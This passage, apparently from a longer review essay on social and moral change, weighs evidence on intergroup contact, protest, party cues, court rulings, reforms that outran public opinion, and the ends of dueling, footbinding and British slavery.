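Experiments suggest that contact does less to improve attitudes toward a whole group than attitudes toward the members people meet. Where researchers measured both, Lowe found that effects on outcomes for the whole group were 0.14σ to 0.20σ smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people met. That comparison rests on about a dozen sets of results, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Clochard also finds a smaller effect for the whole group, though still a clearly positive one. Pettigrew and Tropp thought the difference was minor, because contact was linked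 almost as strongly to attitudes toward the whole group as to attitudes toward the people involved.

Meeting more members of the other group may help. In another experiment in India, which Lowe ran with several colleagues, Hindus worked for six days with either the same Muslim partner or a different one each day. Those with a single partner formed stronger social and economic ties. Only those with several partners changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, perhaps because six people are harder to dismiss as exceptions. But even they did not treat other Muslims differently afterward.

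More contact can also backfire. At youth camps in West Bengal, Hindu boys on teams that were half Muslim were less willing to play with a Muslim stranger afterward than those on teams that were one-fifth Muslim. Even so, both Hindus and Muslims who attended the camps had better attitudes than boys who stayed at home, and their new friendships across religious lines lasted at least a year. Lectures about an inclusive Indian identity seem to have helped.

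Conversation may do more to reduce prejudice than contact alone. In Florida, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers to voters' doors. Some canvassers talked about transgender people and asked voters to consider their perspective, while others talked about recycling. The conversations about transgender people took about ten minutes and increased tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, though later experiments by the same researchers found effects about half as large. Whether the canvasser was transgender made little difference, but such a short meeting is a poor test of how friendship affects prejudice.

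Conversation can reduce prejudice even when no member of the group takes part. In Chennai, the economist Duncan Webb found that people choosing someone to deliver groceries were 32% less likely to hire a transgender worker than another worker. The difference disappeared when they first discussed the choice with two neighbors, mostly because the neighbors spoke up in favor of transgender workers. This is better evidence than the studies of trolley dilemmas that moral argument can persuade people, although the participants may partly have been following what they thought was their neighbors' opinion.

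### Why 4 points cannot be divided by 44

If half of a population supports a right for a minority on a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation (σ) is 50 percentage points. Lowe's 0.08σ then equals 0.08 × 50 = 4 points, so contact would raise support from 50% to 54%.

American support for same-sex marriage rose by 44 points between 1996 and 2022. The 4 and the 44 measure different things, so their ratio, 9%, is not the share of the change that contact explains.

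The 4-point gain is an average among people who received the contact, while the 44-point change is for the whole country, so comparing them requires knowing how many people gained contact. If 34% of Americans came to know a gay person for the first time, and each became 4 points more likely to support same-sex marriage, national support would rise by 0.34 × 4 = 1.4 points, compared with the 7 points that Lee and Mutz's estimate implied.

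The contact in the experiments was also very different from contact within a family. In Lowe's experiments, the median amount was one hour, and half of the programs introduced each participant to only one member of the other group. A mother whose son comes out as gay has known him all his life. More hours would not necessarily make the experiments comparable, since Lowe found no larger effects in longer programs. In Norway, recruits who shared rooms with ethnic minority soldiers for eight weeks came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to say that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Even sharing a room is different from raising a child, and researchers cannot randomly assign which parents have gay children.

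Lowe's experiments covered ethnicity, caste, immigration, religion, politics, gender, class, disability, the police, and relations between farmers and herders, but none was about sexual orientation. The closest were two on transgender people. Clochard's collection has only three papers on prejudice against LGBTQ+ people. Results from mixed-caste cricket teams may not carry over to prejudice against gay people, because people can hide being gay from relatives who already love them.

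Like Lee and Mutz's survey, most experiments miss changes that spread from people with new contact to their neighbors. An experiment in Nigeria avoided this problem by assigning whole communities to a program or a comparison group. In the ten program communities, farmers and herders formed joint committees to spend money on projects such as wells, held public forums and received help with mediation. Attitudes improved compared with the five other communities, even though most residents had taken no direct part. Because the experiment covered only 15 communities and combined several forms of help, it cannot show how much of the improvement was due to contact.

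We therefore can't tell from the experiments how much of the 44 points contact explains. But they make it hard to believe that mixing groups alone would produce a change that large. If contact was a major cause in the case of gay rights, it was probably because the relationships were close, or because new attitudes spread to people who had no such relationships.

### Does contact discourage protest?

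Contact may also change the people who face prejudice. If members of a disadvantaged group get along well with a more powerful group, they may see less injustice and be less willing to protest.

*Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) combined 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups. The correlation (r) between contact and collective action, such as protests and petitions, was −0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means the two are unrelated. If half the group had a lot of contact and half were willing to protest, about 47% of those with a lot of contact would be willing, compared with 53% of the others.

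The true average could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.02, so it may be zero. Contact was also associated with slightly less perceived injustice and slightly less support for policies such as affirmative action. One possible mechanism, according to Shum et al. (2025), is that contact reduces anxiety and the sense of threat, which help motivate people to act together.

Nearly all the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't rule out that friendly contact is linked to less protest because activists avoid making friends in the group they are protesting against. Bad experiences with that group could also explain the link. People with more friendly contact tended to report fewer bad experiences, and those with more bad experiences were more willing to protest. When Reimer and Sengupta took bad experiences into account, the link between friendly contact and collective action disappeared. People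 with less friendly contact may therefore be more willing to protest because they face more discrimination, and not because friendly contact itself discourages protest.

If friendly contact does discourage protest, then contact between groups and contest from below partly work against each other. Contact would make the powerful group more willing to grant equality, but the other group less likely to demand it. A society could then become friendlier while its laws stayed the same. This would be a serious problem for women's suffrage, for example, because parties had little reason to act until women organized. But the measured effect is too small to suggest that contact usually prevents movements from forming.

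Contact can also bring allies to a movement. Reimer, Becker and colleagues, in *Intergroup contact and social change*, cite research in which friendly contact encouraged members of advantaged groups to act on behalf of disadvantaged ones. Reimer and Sengupta describe experiments in which contact made members of a disadvantaged group more willing to take collective action when the advantaged person acknowledged that the inequality was illegitimate or supported changing it.

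In the gay rights movement, the same act often involved both contact between groups and contest from below. Activists urged people to come out, which gave their relatives and colleagues a reason to reconsider their views and made the movement larger and more visible. A worker who came out and asked for equal benefits, for example, showed colleagues that they knew a gay person and also pressed the employer to change its policy.

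## Does public opinion follow protesters, leaders or laws?

Protesters, party leaders and new laws can influence millions of people who have no personal contact with the group affected. All three seem to change what people pay attention to, and what they think others believe, more than they change people's own moral views. Some reforms have lasted even though most people opposed them when they were introduced, and the public took decades to support them, if it ever did.

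### Black-led protest in the 1960s

In 2020 the political scientist Omar Wasow published a study of Black-led protest in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He asked how a minority with little power could influence a white majority that rarely saw a protest in person. He argues that protesters can put an issue in the news and that their tactics affect how reporters write about it, which he calls "agenda seeding".

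The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as fast. Concern about crime and disorder reached about 41% in August 1967, after a summer of riots. Wasow found no sign that either concern grew before presidential elections, as it should have if candidates were leading opinion.

He collected 274,950 front-page headlines from seven newspapers and the text of the Congressional Record. More nonviolent protest on one day predicted more headlines and speeches in Congress about civil rights the next day, after he allowed for existing trends in each. Violent protest predicted more headlines and speeches about riots. But speeches in Congress also predicted later headlines, so politicians still had some influence over the news.

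To study the coverage, Wasow gathered 3,213 newspaper articles about a random sample of 500 protests. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles about nonviolent protests, while "shot" was about three times as common in articles about protests where protesters used violence. When only the police were violent, reporters still wrote mainly about rights. Civil rights leaders counted on this, and they chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police to attack marchers in front of the cameras.

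Wasow then compared how the same counties voted in 1964, 1968 and 1972. He counted a county as exposed if a protest took place within 100 miles in the two years before the election. In counties that were at least 90% white, exposure to nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Exposure to violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

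Riots and votes could have a common cause, such as local racial tension, so Wasow used rainfall as an instrumental variable for the 137 violent protests in the week after Martin Luther King Jr. was assassinated on 4 April 1968. He estimated that violent protest reduced the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in mostly white counties. Rain before the assassination, or later in April when there were few protests, had no clear relationship with the vote, as one would expect if rain affected the vote only by preventing riots.

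The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. Simpler comparisons for the same month give a loss of 1.6 to 1.8 points, less than a third of the rainfall estimate. Neighboring counties also have the same weather, so one rainy week provides far fewer independent comparisons than there are counties.

Wasow also simulated the 1968 election without the April riots, by moving about 2 percentage points of the vote from Richard Nixon to the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, in each county exposed to them. Humphrey won about 75% of the 10,000 simulations. But some voters the riots drove from Humphrey may have chosen the segregationist George Wallace instead of Nixon, and winning back each of them would have improved Humphrey's margin against Nixon by one vote instead of two. The simulation also removes King's assassination, which could have affected the election in other ways.

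Violence by protesters doesn't always reduce support for their cause. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot mobilized some voters and increased local support for spending on public schools. Wasow's results come from a period with more than 750 violent protests, and he acknowledges that fewer might have had a different effect.

### Fourteen recent waves of protest

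Most research on protest concerns famous movements, which could make protest look more effective than it usually is. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, avoid this problem by studying 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, over causes including gun control, immigration, the environment, and racial and gender equality. They find that protests set off a lot of online activity but have minimal effects on opinion, voting and legislation. The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020.

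*Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the methods and estimates more fully. It compares national opinion before and after each wave of protests began, and uses difference-in-differences to compare counties with and without protests. It also looks separately at protests that organizers had planned months ahead, such as the Women's Marches, because no sudden event triggered them. The main survey interviewed about 1,000 people a day from July 2019 to January 2021.

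Tweets about the protesters' issue rose by 0.9 standard deviations when a wave of protests began, and Google searches rose by 1.7, but both returned to normal within about two weeks. The share of people giving liberal answers to questions about the issue rose by only 0.8 percentage points, and almost all of that came from the Floyd protests. In the county comparisons, Gethin and Pons ruled out changes in policy views of more than 1 point.

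Protest size doesn't explain why the Floyd wave was different. The first Women's March drew over 4 million people, more than the Floyd protests, and had no consistent effect on opinion. After Floyd's death, liberal views on racial questions rose by about 4 points nationally, and the share of people intending to vote for Donald Trump fell by 2 to 3 points. But opinion did not clearly move more in counties with protests, so the killing itself and the news coverage may have caused the shift. Reny and Newman (2021), in *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence*, also found a large national shift that was no greater in places with more protest.

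The evidence for a local effect on votes is better. In *Weather to protest*, Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios used rainfall as an instrument for participation in the Floyd protests. They found an early conservative backlash followed by a shift toward the Democrats, mainly because people changed their minds rather than because more Democrats voted. *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact* (King's College London, 2025) puts the gain at 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points in counties with protests, close to Wasow's estimate for nonviolent protest in the 1960s. An effect that small can decide a close election but leaves most people's views unchanged.

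In the latest version of their paper, Gethin and Pons report that the Floyd protests also increased legislative activity on racial issues. They suggest that protests that break the usual rules achieve more than orderly ones, and they find political backlash only when protests turn violent. This fits Wasow's account of Birmingham, where protesters were disruptive and broke the law but did not attack anyone. Still, one exception among 14 is limited evidence for their suggestion, and the Floyd protests also followed a widely watched video of a killing and received exceptional media coverage.

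### Is short-run opinion the right measure?

A movement can succeed without quickly changing many people's minds. Between 1962 and 1963, civil rights protesters made the issue seem more urgent, which gave politicians a reason to act even if few white Americans had become less prejudiced. British abolitionists and American suffragists also aimed much of their effort at legislators.

Protest may also affect young people more than their parents. Gethin and Pons cite a study by Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy, which found that the first Earth Day, in 1970, increased long-run support for environmental protection only among people who were of school age at the time, so a survey of adults that summer would have found little effect. Soumyajit Mazumder found that white people in counties that had civil rights protests in the early 1960s were more liberal on racial questions decades later than white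 people elsewhere, though places that attracted protesters may have differed in other ways.

The results from 2017 to 2022 count against the idea that a large march quickly persuades the public, though they don't show that protest is useless. Gethin and Pons also looked for effects on legislation and mostly found very little, so defenders of protest can't simply argue that it changes laws instead of opinions. A claim that the benefits appear after twenty years is hard to test.

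Their method is also limited to measuring what happens when a wave begins. The American civil rights movement spent decades on lawsuits, training and local organizing before 1963, and a sudden change in opinion would reveal little of that work. *Do Protests Work?*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum that covers only the studies with the strongest methods, seems about right in giving a 90% chance that protests work in some contexts but finding it unclear how widely the results apply.

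### Following party leaders

Many political scientists think ordinary people get their opinions largely from politicians. John Zaller gave the best-known version of this theory in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, people first have to hear a message, which depends on how closely they follow politics. They then accept or reject it, depending partly on whether it comes from their own side. When a pollster asks for their opinion, they answer with whatever considerations come to mind.

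This implies that when leaders of both parties agree, the people who follow politics most closely should be the most likely to share the leaders' view. When the leaders disagree, attentive Democrats and attentive Republicans should disagree with each other most. People who ignore politics should change their views little in either case.

Gabriel Lenz followed the same people over time and found that voters often picked a politician first and adopted that politician's policies later. Agreement between voters and their party would not be enough to show this, since voters may have chosen the party because they already agreed with it.

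Experiments can separate the two more clearly. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* describes an experiment by Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, who found that a party leader's position could move partisans in either a liberal or a conservative direction. The leader was Trump, who had taken both sides of many issues, so the researchers could tell some Republicans that he held the liberal position and others that he held the conservative one. If people supported Trump only because they were conservative, hearing that he favored a liberal policy should not have made them like it more.

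Something similar happens outside experiments. Nemčok (2025) found that when governing parties cut welfare, their own voters moved toward their party's position more than opposition voters did, whatever their ideology or economic interests. Moral standards can shift too. In 2011, 30% of white evangelical Protestants told the Public Religion Research Institute that an official who behaves immorally in private can still do the job ethically. In October 2016, when Trump was the Republican candidate, 72% said so. Trump had not campaigned for that principle, so many evangelicals probably adjusted their standards to fit a candidate they already supported.

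*The effect of real-news party cues* (Skytte, 2025) provides the best recent evidence against a strong version of the theory. Earlier experiments often gave people a short, invented description of a policy and told them plainly where each party stood. Skytte instead took 70 real news articles about political proposals and made two versions of each, one with the parties' positions and one without. In tests on 12,177 Americans, these cues had mostly modest effects.

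One reason may be that real articles contain more information about the policy. In two large experiments, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Cognitive Effort* finds that this information weakens the influence of party cues, while thinking harder does not. This somewhat supports the contest account, because it suggests that dissidents can reduce leaders' influence by supplying facts.

Skytte's experiment may underestimate how much leaders can change opinion over a longer period. People hear their party's position many times, from friends as well as politicians, and some who read the version without cues probably already knew that position. But most experiments measure opinions a few minutes after the cue, and part of the effect may soon wear off.

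Barack Obama's endorsement of same-sex marriage in May 2012 shows how hard it is to judge a leader's influence from a single case. Before the endorsement, Public Policy Polling found that 39% of Black voters in Maryland planned to support the state's same-sex marriage law in a referendum, and later that May it found that 55% did. Yet Lee and Mutz's national survey found no larger shift among Black Americans than among others between 2008 and 2014. The Maryland polls included only a few hundred Black voters, and the effect may have been local or temporary.

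Leaders therefore seem to have the most influence when people know little about an issue or care more about supporting their party than about the issue. This could help explain the recent fall in Republican support for gay rights, but not the long rise before it.

### What marriage laws changed

A new law can affect opinion even if no politician persuades anyone, because people may take it as a sign of what their neighbors accept. *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a review of research on gay and bisexual adults' experiences, describes four possibilities that Andrew Flores and Scott Barclay identified. People may come to see the new rights as legitimate, turn against them, or split into opposing camps, or the law may only reflect opinion that has already changed. The review finds that same-sex marriage laws generally coincided with growing public support for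 gay rights.

Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues studied whether attitudes follow laws, using tests of anti-gay bias that about a million Americans took on the Project Implicit website over 12 years. According to McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019), 35 states legalized same-sex marriage at different times between 2004 and 2015, so the researchers could compare trends in each state before and after the change. Bias was already stable or falling before legalization, and it fell about twice as fast afterward. The other 15 states did not legalize same-sex marriage until the Supreme Court required them to in June 2015, and bias there rose immediately after the ruling.

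McGill University presents this as a contrast between a law a state passes for itself and one the federal government imposes. But courts had also introduced same-sex marriage in most of the 35 states, and many were federal courts overruling state bans. The other 15 states were more conservative than average, so they might have reacted badly however the change came about. A better test would compare states where legislators or voters chose the reform with states where courts imposed it earlier.

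Attitudes may also have helped cause the laws, as Hehman acknowledges. A legislature is most likely to pass a law when local opinion is already moving quickly toward it. The increase in bias in the 15 states was probably small or temporary, since Charlesworth and colleagues found that bias nationwide kept falling for several more years.

### Learning what other people think

Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, measured people's own opinions separately from their beliefs about what other Americans thought. Before the 2015 decision, they showed participants an invented expert opinion that the court was either very likely or very unlikely to rule in favor of same-sex marriage. Those told a favorable ruling was very likely thought other people were more supportive, and were more supportive themselves.

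They then surveyed 1,063 people five times, before and after the actual ruling. After the ruling, participants gave higher estimates of how many Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own views did not reliably change. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard suggests that personal opinions are harder to change because they are tied to other beliefs, such as religious ones.

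This is compatible with Ofosu's result, because Tankard and Paluck's surveys stopped about four weeks after the ruling, and people may gradually adopt a view they believe is normal. Laws might also change behavior without changing opinions. Someone who thinks most of his colleagues accept gay marriage may stop making jokes about it, whatever he privately believes. In another survey, conservatives became less supportive of gay rights and more prejudiced after the ruling, even though average support did not change.

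After granting a right in 2015, the US Supreme Court took one away in 2022, when its decision in *Dobbs* ended the constitutional right to abortion, which most Americans supported. Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, surveyed people before a draft of the decision leaked, after the leak, and after the official ruling. They found little change in whether people thought abortion was moral or should be legal. But between the leak and the ruling, people's estimates of the share of other Americans who supported legal abortion rose by 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points.

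Perceptions therefore moved in the opposite direction to the ruling. Clark and colleagues think people were responding to coverage of opposition to the ruling. Members of the same research group suggest in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* that the 2015 ruling may also have had its effect partly through the public celebrations. If so, protesters and supporters in the street help shape what people conclude about their society from a ruling, and surveys of personal opinion would miss that effect.

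The court did have some direct influence. Republicans became more likely to say that *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision, should be overturned. Respondents' average estimate of when a fetus can survive outside the womb also fell from above 15 weeks, the limit in the Mississippi law before the court, to below it. Doctors usually put that point at 22 weeks or later, so the case seems to have made people's factual beliefs less accurate.

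### Reforms that most people opposed

Britain stopped hanging murderers while a large majority of the public wanted to keep the death penalty. Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder in 1965 for a trial period of five years, and in December 1969 the House of Commons voted by 343 to 185 to make the change permanent. In the British Social Attitudes survey, 74% still supported the death penalty for some crimes in 1986. Support first fell below half in 2014, when it was 48%.

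| Reform | Opinion around the time | Opinion later |
|---|---|---|
| Britain ends hanging for murder, 1965–69 | Large majority for keeping it | 74% for the death penalty in 1986, 48% in 2014 |
| US Supreme Court strikes down bans on interracial marriage, 1967 | 20% approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1968 | 48% approved in 1991, 94% in 2021 |
| France abolishes the death penalty, 1981 | About 62% for keeping it | 55% wanted it back in 2020 |
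| South Africa legalizes same-sex marriage, 2006 | Large majority disapproved of gay relationships | About 70% still considered gay sex wrong in 2015 |

Opinion eventually followed the law in the first two cases, but the law may not have caused the change. According to Gallup, American support for the death penalty also fell, from about 70% in 1986 to 63% in 2014, even though most states kept the punishment. Support fell by 26 points in Britain, and abolition might explain the 19-point difference. The comparison is rough because the pollsters asked different questions and the two countries differed in many other ways.

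The public may also have learned from abolition. British courts overturned the convictions of the Guildford Four in 1989 and the Birmingham Six in 1991, after they had spent many years in prison for bombings they did not commit. Under the old law, the state might have hanged them. People could also see whether society became unsafe without the death penalty, though supporters of hanging could point to the rise in the murder rate after 1965.

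Opinion can swing back after a reform, as it did in France. In Britain, Parliament legalized private sex between men in 1967, but the share of people who thought gay relationships were always or mostly wrong rose from 62% in 1983 to 74% in 1987, during the AIDS epidemic. A law can survive such periods if few voters choose a party because of it and repealing it takes deliberate effort. British MPs repeatedly voted against bringing back hanging, even when most of their constituents wanted it.

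Voters can still punish officials who move ahead of them. When Iowa's Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage in 2009, only about one in four Iowans thought it should be legal. Researchers found that the ruling pressured some people to change their attitudes. But the following year Iowans voted three of the justices out of office, though same-sex marriage remained legal.

### Who prepared the leaders?

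Most of the judges and legislators behind the reforms above were responding to campaigns, even though they acted against the majority. The reforms therefore support the elite account less than they seem to. Richard and Mildred Loving, who brought the interracial marriage case, had been convicted of a crime for marrying, and lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union took their case to the Supreme Court. By then, civil rights lawyers had been challenging segregation in court for decades.

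In the 1980s, the South African gay activist Simon Nkoli was tried for treason alongside anti-apartheid leaders. He told them he was gay, and some later supported equal rights for gay people. After apartheid, the country adopted a constitution that banned discrimination based on sexual orientation, and the courts relied on it to require the state to allow same-sex marriage. The public played a small part in that decision, but gay activists had helped make it possible.

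The people facing execution in Britain could hardly campaign against hanging themselves, so most of the pressure came from reform societies, writers and MPs. The Labour MP Sydney Silverman persuaded the House of Commons to suspend executions in 1948, but the House of Lords refused. In 1955 the publisher Victor Gollancz and the writer Arthur Koestler helped found a national campaign, which drew attention to cases such as that of Timothy Evans, who was hanged in 1950 for a murder his neighbor probably committed. Silverman tried again in 1956, but the Lords blocked him, and he did not succeed until 1965.

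When France abolished the death penalty, campaigners and leaders were hard to separate. Robert Badinter, a defense lawyer, watched the execution of one of his clients in 1972 and then spent years fighting the death penalty in court. François Mitterrand openly opposed it while running for president in 1981, even though polls showed that most people supported it. After he won, he made Badinter justice minister, and Badinter took the abolition bill through parliament.

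These examples differ from women's suffrage in countries where an outside power imposed it, because domestic campaigners had spent years making the arguments and bringing the court cases that leaders later acted on. They fit what Rehren and Blunden call the indirect route, in which argument persuades a few people who can change an institution. In Britain, a few hundred legislators were enough to end hanging, but supporters of the death penalty remained a majority for nearly half a century afterwards.

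## Can a new sense of honor end an accepted practice?

Parliament could end hanging without persuading the public, because only the state hanged people. Dueling and footbinding were harder to stop by law, since private individuals and families carried them on. Gentlemen fought duels in Britain for centuries although dueling was illegal, and China's Manchu rulers tried and failed to abolish footbinding in 1665. In *The Honor Code* (2010), Appiah argues that both practices ended when they began to bring dishonor, and that British slavery ended the same way. His account explains well why earlier arguments and laws achieved so little, but it explains less about what changed.

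### Dueling, footbinding and slavery

A gentleman who refused a proper challenge to a duel lost his standing among other gentlemen. Critics called the custom irrational because the result did not depend on who was in the wrong (Appiah, 2023). Voltaire wrote that dueling was "forbidden by reason, by religion, and by all the laws", and Appiah says this was already a truism.

The Duke of Wellington fought a duel in 1829, while he was prime minister, because the Earl of Winchilsea had publicly accused him of dishonesty. Wellington missed and Winchilsea fired into the air. Killing Winchilsea would have forced Wellington at least to resign. Appiah thinks dueling was already losing its purpose, which was to set gentlemen apart from everyone else. Merchants, lawyers and doctors had taken it up, so it looked vulgar to the aristocracy. A growing popular press also let ordinary readers laugh at it,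 and Appiah thinks ridicule did more than moral objections to end dueling.

Footbinding had lasted for nearly a thousand years. Small feet showed that a girl came from a respectable family and had stayed close to home. Critics had objected for centuries, but according to The Carletonian's report on a lecture by Appiah, the practice became shameful only in the 1890s, when Chinese officials and intellectuals grew more aware of how foreigners saw their country. In 1898, three years after Japan defeated China, the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that there was "nothing which makes us objects of ridicule so much as footbinding". As prominent families gave up footbinding, the families who had copied them had less reason to continue.

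Appiah argues that honor contributed to British abolition in several ways. One was national pride, since Britain and its rebellious American colonies had shamed each other over slavery. Another was rivalry between industrial towns, which competed to send Parliament the earliest or largest petition. His most original claim is that British workers could take slavery as an insult to themselves. They wanted respect for manual labor, which people had long looked down on, and slavery associated it with the most despised people in the empire. In the lecture that The Carletonian reported, Appiah said these workers were protecting their own standing as a class, not "the dignity of the slave".

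### Davis's objections

Davis reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books. He thought Appiah had made a valuable point about national honor and the dignity of labor, but he did not accept honor as the single cause of any of these changes.

On dueling, he argues that changes in social class came first. Economically successful men were displacing the aristocracy, and newspapers and wider literacy brought the rest of the population into the discussion. The old moral and legal objections then had more force because more people could press them. Some critics did say that Wellington should have treated the insult with contempt, which suggests a new idea of honorable conduct. But Davis complains that Appiah does not explain where this idea came from or whether it lasted.

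The honor account fits slavery worst. Appiah's account requires that the arguments against slavery had long been familiar without having any effect. Davis replies that people around the world had accepted slavery for thousands of years with hardly any protest, and that large numbers of Britons, French and Americans came across antislavery arguments only in the late eighteenth century. Most of them therefore had little chance to act on those arguments earlier. Christopher Leslie Brown's view that many Britons already disliked the slave trade is compatible with this, because someone can dislike a distant trade without having heard a case for abolishing it. Davis adds that ridicule, which helped discredit dueling and footbinding, is almost unthinkable as a weapon against slavery.

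The claim about workers also has a timing problem. About 1.5 million people, many of them workers, signed petitions in the last months before emancipation. The claim may help explain the size of that final campaign, but not why Quakers started the movement or why Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. We also can't tell from a signature whether the signer felt insulted as a worker or simply pitied the slaves.

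### A promise among enough families

Footbinding is a better test, because scholars have proposed several competing explanations and interviewed thousands of women who lived through its end. Mothers usually began binding when a girl was between five and eight. They bent her four smaller toes under the foot and wrapped it tightly to stop it from growing. In the most severe form, this eventually broke the arch.

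The political scientist Gerry Mackie, in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), explains footbinding as a convention, like driving on the left. Parents bound their daughters' feet because they believed nobody respectable would marry a girl with natural feet, so even parents who hated the custom had the same reason to follow it as everyone else.

Suppose 101 families marry their children to one another. If all of them bind their daughters' feet, each family's position is worth 0 points. If one family stops alone, its position falls to −32, because its daughters cannot marry well. Each additional family that stops raises the value of stopping by 1 point, because its sons will accept a bride with natural feet. It also raises the value of binding by 0.2 points, because small feet become rarer and stand out more.

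| Other families that have stopped | Value of binding | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −32 |
| 35 | 7 | 3 |
| 40 | 8 | 8 |
| 100 | 20 | 68 |

Every family would be much better off if they all stopped, but no family will go first. Suppose 36 families promise not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Each family has 35 partners, so its position is worth 3, up from 0. A family could get 7 by breaking the promise, so the promise has to be public and breaking it has to be shameful.

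The other 65 families still do better by binding. But suppose the 36 persuade people that binding is more harmful than they thought, which lowers the value of binding by 4 points and raises the value of stopping by 4. Stopping then becomes the better choice once 30 other families have stopped, instead of 40. Since 36 already have, the rest follow.

Chinese reformers used much the same methods. Missionaries founded the first society against footbinding in 1874 and asked converts to make this double promise, an idea they took from American campaigns against alcohol. Chinese reformers founded their own society in 1897, which grew to 300,000 members. The societies publicized the harm and told people that the rest of the world did not bind women's feet. In later work, Mackie reports that villagers in Senegal who had never heard of his theory invented a similar pledge to end female genital cutting.

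The model also predicts that a convention will end quickly if it ends at all. Mackie's main evidence comes from a rural area south of Beijing, where the share of women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. But these are the women's birth years, as an article quoted in Big Think's *How to Change Society* makes clear. A girl born in 1899 would have reached the usual age for binding around 1906, more than ten years after the national campaign began. If 94% of girls her age still had their feet bound, the campaign had done little there by then. The practice still collapsed within about twenty years, but later than Mackie's account suggests.

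His assumption about marriage is also doubtful. In *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012), Melissa Brown, Laurel Bossen, Hill Gates and Damian Satterthwaite-Phillips analyzed interviews with 7,314 rural women. About 99% had married, though only 66% of those who married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. Outside the province of Sichuan, women with bound feet mostly did not marry into wealthier families than other women.

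Mackie could reply that families acted on what they believed, and 36% of the women connected footbinding with marriage. A false belief can last if testing it means risking a daughter's future. But in villages where many women with natural feet had husbands, parents could see that the risk was small.

### Did binding keep girls at work?

Bossen and Gates think the main reason for footbinding was economic. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), they draw on interviews with 1,800 elderly women to argue that binding made young girls sit still and work with their hands. The girls spun thread, wove cloth and made other goods, often for sale. When factories began to produce thread and cloth more cheaply, this work lost its value and parents had less reason to bind their daughters' feet.

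One woman told Bossen and Gates that her mother bound her feet when she was seven, warning that otherwise nobody would want her as a daughter-in-law. At home, her mother made her sit and spin. The girl also spun for other people, who paid her in money or steamed bread. Her mother gave marriage as the reason for the binding but also gained a worker, and the interview cannot show which mattered more to the mother.

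Girls' work could be worth a great deal. A woman from Hubei told Melissa Brown that when her family sold a hemp bag she had woven, the money could buy about ten days' rice for eight people. She had bound feet and a large dowry, but her family still married her to a much poorer man.

Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, tested the explanation on surveys of about 7,500 women from 12 inland provinces. With controls for county, year of birth, family wealth and other factors, girls who did handwork for sale, wages or exchange had about 1.6 times the odds of having bound feet. If half of other girls had bound feet, about 62% of the girls who did such work would have had them. The result held up in Sichuan, but in the other 11 provinces together it was no longer clearly different from zero when the researchers repeatedly resampled the data.

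Two-thirds of the women asked had heard as girls that the government prohibited footbinding, but this made no difference to whether they had bound feet. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips take this as a sign that the bans were ineffective. The evidence is only indirect, because parents decided whether to bind their daughters' feet, and officials may have publicized the bans most where people were still binding.

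Other results from the same surveys fit the economic explanation less well. Girls with bound feet did not spin more thread per day than girls without, although that comparison covered only 137 women. The average girl learned to spin about six years after her mother first bound her feet. Binding had to start while a girl's feet were still growing, and she could do other handwork in the meantime, but the gap makes it harder to believe that most mothers bound their daughters' feet to make them spin. In *Footbinding, Hypergamy, and Handicraft Labor*, Nichols (2021) says that supporters of the labor explanation have lacked a direct way to test it.

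The loss of handwork is a more convincing explanation for the end of footbinding in the countryside than handwork is for its existence. Bossen and Gates found that footbinding declined earlier where girls did no commercial handwork. In some markets, raw cotton came to sell for more than the thread girls spun from it. The evidence for cities is much thinner. As Melissa Brown told the Harvard Gazette (2018), textile mills opened in coastal and urban areas at the same time as footbinding ended there, so it is unclear whether people were responding to the campaigns or to cheap cloth.

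Mackie thinks the two explanations are compatible. When Gates told him that her rural interviewees almost never remembered hearing campaigners, he replied that the campaign may have influenced villages indirectly, through the example of elite families.

### Sugar and unbinding in Taiwan

Taiwan provides the best evidence for separating the effects of campaigns against footbinding from the effects of work, because the campaign there started about ten years before the main economic change. Japan took control of the island in 1895. Japanese officials considered footbinding a corrupt custom but feared a backlash if they banned it, so they discouraged it through newspapers, school visits and societies run by local elites.

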